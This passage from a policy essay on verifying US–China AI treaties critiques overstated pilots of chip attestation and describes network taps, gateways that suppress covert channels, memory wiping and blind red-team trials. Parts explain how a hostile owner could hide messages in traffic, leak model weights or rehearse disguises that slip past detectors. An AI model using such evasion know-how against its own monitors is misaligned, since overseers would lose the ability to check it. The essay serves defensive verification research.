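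A RAND security guide includes a claim, attributed to Vaultody, that products like Intel's and AMD's protect against physical attacks. No demonstration supports it, and Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent. Many readers will still take the claim as RAND's advice. Relying on it for a treaty would be a worse mistake than trusting AICert, because a state that owns the machines has physical access to them.

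| Text | Demonstration cited | What the writers claim | Their caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack, 2026 | 2024 pilot | Organisations can test private data together, and could do so at scale today | Great powers could probably break it; don't assume it protects state secrets |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | 2024 pilot and AICert | People have tried confidential evaluations, and a certificate tool exists | Provers could probably get around chip-based checks until research advances |
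| *AViD Workshop 2026* | OpenMined's confidential auditing | Developers and outsiders can cooperate more closely | Trusted hardware alone would probably not be enough against a state |
| RAND, 2025 | AICert | It belongs on a list of available products | Still under development; not for production use |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Its own model lease | Parties with conflicting interests can share a model on agreed terms | Not deployable as it is; security needs more testing |
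| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Points to chips on sale | Low-sensitivity checks are possible at a limited scale | Highly sensitive work needs serious investment |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024, executive summary | None | Minimal confidential testing will probably be available soon | Current chips may not withstand states |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025, abstract | None | A treaty based on tracking chips would work if implemented today | Advances in AI could weaken it |
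| Shih and colleagues, 2026, abstract | None | The two countries could cooperate on verification | Methods vary in maturity and need testing |

Every row has a caveat, and most of the caveats concern hostile states or unfinished security work. This is strong evidence that specialists have not misled one another, but weaker evidence that nine groups reached the same view independently, because the groups overlap. Miles Brundage co-wrote the RAND working paper and the Oxford report, and belongs to AVERI, which later ran one of the Gemini evaluations. Aaron Scher led both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reports and worked on the Oxford one. People in such a small field tend to know what a pilot left out, but officials and journalists who read one article about it usually don't.

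### Claims by the developers

Some of the overstatement began with the organisations that built the systems. In their account of the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues write that participants did not need to trust the cloud provider, because attestation guarantees the integrity and confidentiality of the protected machine. But Microsoft ran the cloud, and the services that checked the attestation reports belonged to Microsoft and NVIDIA. Trask and colleagues add that anybody could run such a service, but that participants must trust whoever does. So the partners relied on Microsoft in the trial, although a different setup might have avoided this.

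The Future of Life Institute went further in presenting its model lease with Mithril Security. It wrote that hardware-backed measures answer the concern that rules on AI computing are either unenforceable or "enforceable only with intrusive surveillance". In the next sentence, it acknowledged that the security of these measures needs testing and improvement "for some scenarios". A treaty between rivals is presumably one of those scenarios, in which case the measures do not yet answer the concern where it is most serious.

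The institute also described a way to create "unfalsifiable cryptographic proof" of which code and data produced a model, and suggested that this could verify whether a developer had exceeded a limit on computing. The mathematics behind a digital signature may well be impossible to defeat in practice. But the proof also depends on a chip keeping its key secret and on the developer doing no other training, and cryptography cannot guarantee either condition.

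Developers have a reason to describe their work favourably, though they usually include caveats in the same document. Policy writers rarely have time to rerun the experiments, so they tend to repeat the developers' description. They are more likely to repeat the claims in its first paragraph than the caveats in its section on future work.

### How false confidence could develop

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They write that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several would reinforce each other. A 2026 newspaper article, Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, instead reports that RAND scholars think "at least six"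 layers are necessary for a full picture, and it lists five, leaving out the sensors.

Here the distortion made verification look harder than the researchers had said, but the same article makes a start-up's product look easier to rely on. It reports that software from Lucid Computing, which runs inside the protected area of an AI chip, "can confirm" whether the chip is running a specific model or being used for training. It adds that such tools can't find hidden data centres and depend on the goodwill of the party under inspection. Anyone who repeated only the first statement would imply that the product works without that goodwill.

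Writers use "feasible" to mean different things, so the word can mislead even when it is quoted accurately. For Trask and colleagues, the question in the 2024 pilot was "not one of technical feasibility" but whether organisations could use the tools to agree on a computation and carry it out. Scher and Thiergart call verification of many international agreements "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", but they also write that the vast majority of the approaches they survey are not ready and need years of research. Both statements can be true because Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors with physical access to data centres to substitute for much of the missing technology.

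*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, lists hardware that attests to what AI developers and operators do as one of several options. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a civil society project's summary of the brief, reports its conclusion that incremental approaches "could be feasible", beginning with tracking chips and moving towards checks built into the hardware. The advisers were describing a gradual path that might succeed, the pilot was about two organisations working together, and the experts were assuming inspectors on site. An official could still combine these sources and conclude that attestation works, that experts consider AI treaties verifiable, and that the UN agrees, with a source to cite for each part.

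Negotiators might then rely on checks that nobody has tried to defeat. Suppose a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, so it will comply only if it expects at least a 50% chance of detection. The other side's negotiators have read about successful trials and believe the chance is 80%, so they expect the state to comply. The first state's engineers have practised on their own chips and know that the chance is 30%. The state would therefore cheat, with an expected gain equal to 40% of what it would gain if undetected (70% of that gain minus 30% of an equal loss).

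A mistaken 80% figure would deter cheating as well as a correct one if both states believed it, but a state considering cheating has a strong reason to test it. The verifying state could buy the same chips and try the same attacks, but successful pilots might persuade it not to.

False confidence could also weaken the rest of the agreement. Host governments dislike foreign inspectors, and a signed report from a chip is much less intrusive than a team with cameras. If negotiators believe the chip is sufficient, they may give up inspections to get a deal. This would be an especially bad trade if Scher and Thiergart are right that physical access can make up for immature technology, because the negotiators would be giving up a working method for an immature one. The Future of Life Institute's suggestion that hardware can remove the need for intrusive surveillance encourages this trade.

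One remedy is to report a test's limits alongside its result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels to standardise what different kinds of audit can and cannot conclude. It recommends the first level for advanced AI developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and calls for more pilots. A similar label for the 2024 trial, such as "public stand-ins, five rows of data, one machine, no attacker", would have been short enough for policy writers to copy along with the result.

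### Have officials relied on the demonstrations?

The clearest sign of harm would be a government accepting attestation as its main check on a rival, or giving up inspections in exchange for it. The agreements announced so far between Washington and Beijing include neither. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* describes the texts the two governments published after Trump and Xi met in September 2026. The American text announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (the administration's term for AI) and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese text covered continuing the dialogue, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. The article describes all of these as voluntary confidence-building measures, without enforcement or verification mechanisms.

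The agenda for their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, was similar. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Reuters he expected the two sides to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and to share ways of testing advanced systems. Sharing test methods would not by itself let either side check that the other had run the tests. The two governments had discussed the warning system in September, but it was not yet operating, and communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. Any official text from Shenzhen that provided for verification would go beyond both this agenda and the September statements.

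Negotiators in these talks haven't agreed to use any verification tools, so they can't yet have relied on untested ones. This is only modest evidence that they understand the tools' limits. Governments might also leave out verification because they don't want binding restrictions.

There is little direct evidence of what officials think. Free Times reports that the US government considers verification tools too immature to support an international treaty. If the report is accurate, it counts strongly against the worry about false confidence, at least in Washington. But the article names no official, department or document, and it describes the six layers carelessly, which are both reasons not to rely on it. The US government's research agreement with OpenMined is consistent with the reported view, since the agreement's aims include voluntary standards, but agreeing to study a technology doesn't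 show how mature the government thinks it is.

Some people outside government who talk to officials say the tools aren't ready. Jeremie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government in 2024. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that Trump and Xi might want to stop AI development quickly after a disaster, but that the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not exist today. Harris is arguing for more preparation, so he has some reason to emphasise the gap, but officials he advises are unlikely to get false confidence from him.

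Companies that develop verification tools send a more mixed message. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says these technologies "can let" the two countries slow down together without naive trust, as if the tools were ready. Yet it begins with a request from leading figures at the major AI developers, made on 28 July 2026, for the US government to support *developing* such tools. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the start-up Lucid Computing, cites Amodo's own survey of the field, which grades testing against opponents as one of the field's least developed parts. Lucid has an interest in saying so, because it is describing its project to do that testing, but the fact that both companies published the weakness suggests the industry isn't trying to hide it.

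The available evidence therefore suggests that exaggeration has so far affected accounts of the trials more than policy. It would be more likely to affect policy if a crisis produced sudden demand for a treaty, as in Harris's scenario. Officials would have days or weeks to find out what verification methods existed, and would be much more likely to read a short article about a successful pilot than the account of its limitations. They would also have a strong political motive to believe the article.

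Too much pessimism would also do harm. A government that doesn't want an agreement can call the technology immature indefinitely, much as the Reagan administration treated the uncertainty in seismic measurements as a fatal flaw. Panda (2026) draws on the history of nuclear arms control in *Trust, but P(verify)* to argue that good verification avoids worst-case thinking, and that technical work should start even when an agreement looks unlikely. No method will withstand every attack an analyst can imagine, so a verifier that demands such a method will never sign an agreement. Panda also proposes an exchange among verification experts. If it included specialists from both countries, they could find out which tools each side's engineers trust before diplomats had to choose between them.

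## What test would count as evidence against a hostile owner?

To find out whether a verification tool would catch a cheat, someone has to try to cheat. Experts from two rival states could not learn this just by sharing information. Tests differ in how much freedom they give the person trying to cheat, and the table orders five of them by how much evidence a pass would give that the tool works against a hostile owner.

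| Test | What a pass would show | Finished for AI | Planned or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration | The tool runs, and two organisations can use it together | Five systems, 2023 to 2026 | Larger models and clusters |
| Independent design review | Outsiders found no serious flaw in the parts they examined | Reviews of commercial confidential computing | Public comment on a design built around network taps |
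| Red team with remote access | The attackers found no way to cheat through software | In part, by researchers attacking their own detectors | A 16-GPU testbed in Europe |
| Red team that holds the hardware | The attackers failed even with the machines in their hands | Attacks on commercial TEEs, which succeeded | The same testbed |
| Joint exercise between rivals, with planted violations | Each side caught what the other was willing to try | No known case | Contests and expert exchanges that could lead to one |

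### What each kind of attacker can try

A design review is cheap, and reviewers can consider attacks that no red team could stage, such as a government forcing a chip maker to hand over its keys. But they study only the plan, and the installed machine that a cheat would attack may differ from it. A review also covers only what the client asks for. NCC Group's review of Google's Confidential Space, for example, left out the underlying Intel technology.

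Like a system administrator, a red team with remote access can change software, reschedule jobs and make training look like ordinary requests, but it can't open a server. If the team can't cheat undetected, the prover's own technical staff would probably struggle to do so remotely. Rahman and Tajdari came close to this test when they let an evader study the inner workings of their previous classifier. But they played the evader themselves, and people who have built a detector may not look very hard for ways to defeat it.

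The party being inspected under a treaty owns the building, so a realistic red team needs physical possession of the machines, ideally with spares it can destroy. Researchers have already attacked commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs) this way and obtained secret keys. Those attacks don't show that attestation would also fail when combined with guards, outside measurements and reruns, so that combination needs its own test.

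A joint exercise would test verifiers against the rival they fear. An AI exercise could use rival hosts who try to cheat. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 had rival hosts, but they did not cheat. Field Test 34 did include cheating, but its hosts were not the inspectors' rivals.

### A design in which each side trusts only its own chips

In Cankaya's low-trust design, the two sides tap a data centre's traffic and rerun a sample of the work, so they do not need the chip's signature. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of this design, recommends that researchers largely give up on processors that two rival states could both trust. It cites nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides would trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

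The design lets each side check the other instead of trusting it. A splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover computes the same hashes from its own records, so it would notice if the tap sent out anything else, such as a piece of a model. Either side can remove a splitter it distrusts and examine it in a laboratory.

Reruns use a similar precaution. Checking a job quickly takes a powerful GPU, which is too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. Each side therefore pairs its GPU with a small, simple device that gives the GPU the job's inputs but not the answer the prover declared, so a compromised GPU can't pass by repeating that answer. The device then compares the GPU's answer with the declared one.

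A data centre owner could still hide a message inside ordinary traffic. Internet connections carry some numbers that can take almost any value, and the exact timing of each packet is also free to vary. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a gateway that overwrites the free numbers and evens out the timing before traffic leaves. The replacement numbers have to be random, because predictable ones would let outsiders hijack connections. But whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them. The two sides therefore choose them together:

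1. Each side's device picks a number and sends the other a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it.
2. Both devices reveal their numbers.
3. The gateway uses a value derived from both, so neither side can steer the result.

This gateway is meant to stop the results of a hidden training run from leaving through the wires. Keeping them in would make the run much less useful, but the gateway doesn't stop the run itself. Stopping a technician from walking out with a disk requires physical monitoring, which Cankaya and colleagues leave out of their specification, along with undeclared data centres. In general, taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) states in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026).

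An attack on the gateway would measure how fast data can leak out, and the treaty's rule determines how low that rate must be. If a red team could smuggle out 1,000 bits a second, copying out a model whose weights fill two terabytes would take more than 500 years. At a million bits a second it would take about six months, which a patient state might accept. A model's answers are far smaller than its weights. If a word fragment takes 16 bits, 1,000 bits a second is enough for about 60 fragments a second, so a state could keep a forbidden model inside the building and read its answers. A gateway could therefore pass a test for a rule on training but fail one for a rule on use.

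Memory wiping clears a machine and checks that no hidden model remains. The verifier fills the machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it within a time limit. A hidden model would leave too little room for all the random data, so some answers would be missing or would arrive late from somewhere else. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of several hundred chips would take tens of minutes, while wiping their disks would take hours. The method fails if the machine can fetch the answers from a neighbour quickly enough, so engineers may have to disconnect it first.

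### How much of this exists

The hardware for taps is mostly ordinary. Stock exchanges already use devices that copy and timestamp traffic at very high speed. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost, and taps on the links between the chips inside would add roughly 0.2–1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million for the outside links and $20–150 million for the inside ones.

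The inside taps bring back part of the problem that the design was supposed to avoid, because a verifier that wanted complete coverage would again need a chip company's cooperation, although it would not have to trust that company's signature. Optical fibre is easy to split, but the shortest links use copper, and a copper tap needs either the switch maker or the maker of the signal-boosting chips to add a new interface. Cankaya expects at least a year of work before anyone could manufacture one.

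In April 2026, Cankaya still listed demonstrations and pilots as future work and suggested starting with a data centre that only runs finished models. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* reports that Amodo Design, which develops verification tools, is working on several parts of the design and hiring for them. The paper lists traffic-cleaning gateways and memory probes among the problems most ready for engineers.

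Amodo also grades the field's progress in a status report, which Lucid Computing summarises in the announcement of its own testbed. By Lucid's account, the algorithms for rerunning work have made significant progress, but the security of the rerun servers, the reporting of results, the assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits are all "not on track", and red-teaming of recomputation has not started. Lucid has an interest in stressing these gaps, but its summary is consistent with Cankaya's own list of unfinished work.

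In a later blog post, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) also says that the tools weren't ready to deploy in December 2026. He describes himself as a non-expert and researched the post largely with AI agents. He thinks a treaty to pause training at that point would probably have meant shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. If he is right, untested tools would not prevent an emergency treaty, but they would make it more expensive, and governments would be under pressure to declare the tools ready.

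### A testbed with a separate attacker

Lucid's project is the most concrete plan for attacking a complete system. The company says it is building the testbed inside a government-funded research institute in Europe that runs clusters for domestic users. The first version will add monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, while they do real work. Lucid wants to check claims about where the machines are, what they are doing, and which model they have loaded.

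A control board that starts before the rest of the server will check its firmware and sign its power readings. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) will attest which software and model are running. Special network equipment will limit and record traffic without keeping its contents. Another machine in the cluster will compare all these signals with a signed list of declared jobs and issue a receipt. An attacker who forged one signal would therefore have to make it agree with the others.

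Lucid will build and repair the system, and the institute will decide how to attack it. Lucid won't see the attack plan in advance, and the two will agree before testing on how to publish the results, including failures. This removes several weaknesses of the earlier demonstrations, because Lucid can't steer the attackers away from parts it is worried about or quietly drop a trial that goes badly. The institute will also run the machines, so it will attack with an owner's access. The planned attacks include replacing components, forging attestation reports, falsifying power readings, hiding network traffic and physically tampering with the equipment.

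The published targets are less demanding than the set-up:

- The estimate of computing work from power use should be within 10% of benchmark values for the H100.
- The system should detect an unauthorised change in the GPUs' location.
- It should detect network traffic above approved limits.
- Engineers should fix every vulnerability rated high or critical that the testers find.

A 10% error on 16 GPUs amounts to the work of 1.6 GPUs, which hardly matters. At a site with 100,000 similar GPUs, the same error in one direction would hide the work of 10,000. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those GPUs would pass the 10²⁴-operation threshold proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in about 28 hours. Errors in a large cluster may partly cancel out, but a dishonest owner would try to push them all in the same direction.

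The targets for location and traffic don't specify a detection rate or a number of attempts, so catching one clumsy move might count as success. The target for repairs is easiest to meet if the attackers find very little. A government should therefore judge the results more by how many people attacked the system, for how long and with what equipment than by whether the system met its targets.

Lucid acknowledges that 16 GPUs are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved the problem of scaling to 100,000, and that the system can't see undeclared machines. It writes that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack". The project has an 18-month schedule, and when Lucid announced it, the company had no results and was still asking laboratories and governments which claims it should attack first. Even a bad result would be useful, because the field has plenty of successful demonstrations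 and very few published accounts of how a complete system fails.

### How many violations to plant

A red team's report usually lists the weaknesses it found. A treaty negotiator also needs to know how likely the check is to detect a disguised violation when it examines one (r in the earlier sampling formula). A blind trial can estimate this by having one team plant violations among honest jobs and inspectors try to find them without knowing how many there are or where.

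If inspectors detect a fraction r of violations, the chance that they find all n planted violations is rⁿ. At a detection rate of 95%, that chance is 5.1% for 58 violations and 4.8% for 59. Finding all 59 therefore gives 95% confidence that the inspectors would catch at least 95% of violations of that kind. Inspectors who caught only 90% would find all 59 in about one trial in 500.

| Violations planted, all caught | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence |
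|---|---|
| 5 | About 55% or more |
| 14 | 80% or more |
| 29 | 90% or more |
| 59 | 95% or more |
| 299 | 99% or more |

Requiring a perfect score would also reject good tools. A check that catches 98% of violations has only a 30% chance of finding all 59. The organisers could plant 93 violations instead and allow one miss, which supports the same conclusion. They must choose the number of violations and allowed misses before the trial, because a team that keeps adding violations until the score looks good enough has much weaker evidence.

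An inspector who flags every job would catch all 59 dishonest ones, so the trial also needs thousands of honest jobs to show that false alarms are rare. These take almost no effort to collect, since the machines are running them anyway.

The right number of violations to plant depends on how the state would cheat. In the earlier example, a state ran 300 illicit workloads among a million, and the verifier sampled 1% of them. If the verifier detected 55% of the illicit workloads it sampled, a rate that five catches out of five would support, it would have an 81% chance of catching at least one. A 95% detection rate would raise that chance to 94%. If the state needs only one illicit workload, the chance of catching it is below 1% at either rate, because the verifier will probably never sample it. Planting more violations wouldn't help in that case, and the verifier should sample more workloads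 instead.

The organisers also have to decide what counts as one violation. Slipping a disguised job in front of inspectors tests only the inspection. A test of the whole system requires a complete campaign of cheating, in which the inspectors choose which jobs to sample, investigate alarms and hear the host's excuses. If each campaign takes a week, 59 campaigns take more than a year on one cluster.

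Published estimates of sampling often leave out r, the chance that a check detects a violation it examines. The appendix to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day, with 100 more GPUs producing mathematical proofs for a random sample of about 11,000 requests. If every proof is sound, the verifier can be 95% confident that the prover misreported less than 0.028% of requests that day. That is a tight bound for such a small sample, but it still allows nearly five million misreported requests. The bound also assumes that r is 1. A proof shows that a declared computation produced a declared output, so it wouldn't catch a forbidden job that the prover had declared accurately but disguised as a harmless one. If r were only one half, the bound would double.

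### Why a perfect score could mislead

The calculation applies only to the kind of violation tested. Testing 59 copies of one disguise provides strong evidence about that disguise but almost none about others. Rahman and Tajdari's retrained classifier, for example, did much worse on a disguise it hadn't seen. Supporting the 95% figure separately for each of ten kinds of disguise takes 590 planted violations. Being 95% confident that it holds for all ten at once takes about 1,040, or 104 of each. Red teams test only the disguises they think of, and repeating those tests doesn't make up for the kinds they miss.

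A state that rehearses in secret on its own copies of the equipment can find out which disguises work. If 95% of disguises fail and 5% get through every time, the state will use one from the 5%, and its chance of getting caught on that check will be close to zero. A trial of randomly chosen disguises would measure the average detection rate, 95%, but the verifier needs to know the rate for the disguise that is hardest to detect.

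*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that rehearsal helps less than this suggests, because an attacker has to get past every layer of defence on every attempt, using a flaw that open red-teaming has missed. This is a good argument for combining checks that fail in different ways, but it is weaker for any check whose design the prover has to approve. In this design, both sides sign the inspection software before it runs, so the prover has plenty of time to study it.

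Keeping records helps correct for this. The prover has to store the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires, so inspectors can recheck an old job with software that didn't exist when the job ran. A state that beat every current check could still be caught by a later one. But the state would have to approve the new software too, and negotiators should expect trouble over that. The agreement could specify in advance how to interpret a refusal.

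Secret rehearsal can also help the verifier. Its own intelligence agencies can buy the same equipment, attack it without publishing anything and report the results to their government. This is probably the best evidence a government can get about a rival's abilities, and it doesn't need the rival's permission. But the other side has no reason to believe the result. If American agencies announced that a system was secure, China would wonder what flaws they had found and kept secret.

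A public report on how a system failed could teach a less capable state an attack it would never have discovered. The risk is smaller with a leading power, whose specialists can probably find the same flaw themselves. Secrecy would then mainly hide the flaw from the verifier's allies and the engineers who could repair it. Much also depends on whether a repair is possible. Software can be changed in days, but Cankaya and colleagues note that nobody can patch malicious changes to a chip's silicon after deployment. A sensible compromise would be to publish immediately which claims failed, how often and how much effort the attacks took, and to withhold the technical details until engineers had repaired or replaced the equipment.

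### Could rivals test each other?

Several American proposals would create parts of a joint exercise. Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of their Institute for Progress report, recommends faster work on verification for "mutually distrustful parties" and diplomacy that keeps international cooperation possible. The longer report proposes a contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements. This would become a joint exercise if a Chinese team entered and a Chinese host agreed to be inspected. But the shorter version also calls for extending the American lead over China to gain leverage in negotiations. Chinese officials who read this may wonder whether an American testbed is meant to verify an agreement or to learn about their data centres.

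*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the US government run a verification project, bring in NVIDIA under a defence contract and consider working with similar efforts abroad, such as Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. Working with Britain would be easier than working with China, but it would have the same limitation as the British–Norwegian warhead exercises, in which neither ally had much reason to deceive the other. Panda's proposed exchange among verification experts could include both the US and China but would not, by itself, test any equipment.

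None of this is yet an exercise with planted violations, but the practical obstacles look manageable. The two sides could use a small cluster in a third country and openly available models, so that neither would expose a secret. Each would take a turn as host and plant violations for the other to find. Before each round, the host would give a neutral referee a sealed list of what it had planted, and the referee would open it after the inspectors had named the violations they suspected. The list would prevent a host from claiming afterwards that a planted violation was a malfunction, or that a malfunction was a planted violation.

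The exercise would also give both governments practice in handling real malfunctions. Under the low-trust design, each deliberately triggered fault can leak one bit of information to the verifier, which threatens the prover's secrets. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on what fault rate will count as suspicious. An exercise with real machines would show whether that rate is close to the one honest operators produce. Diplomats would learn from arguing over a mock accusation which records they need and how long it takes to get them.

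The drawback is that neither side would use its best tricks, because an attack is most useful while the other side doesn't know about it. A government that hoped to cheat later would lose on purpose, or at least win only with methods it was willing to reveal. A perfect score by the inspectors would therefore overstate how well the system resists a real attempt. A miss would be more informative, because it would show that even a method the host was willing to reveal could succeed.

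Governments could partly get around this by running the most important test privately. Each side would have its own specialists attack identical copies of the agreed equipment, then report only whether it was still willing to sign. A government that had found a way to cheat might be glad to sign, but its rival would have spent the same months looking for the same flaw, with a strong reason to find it first.
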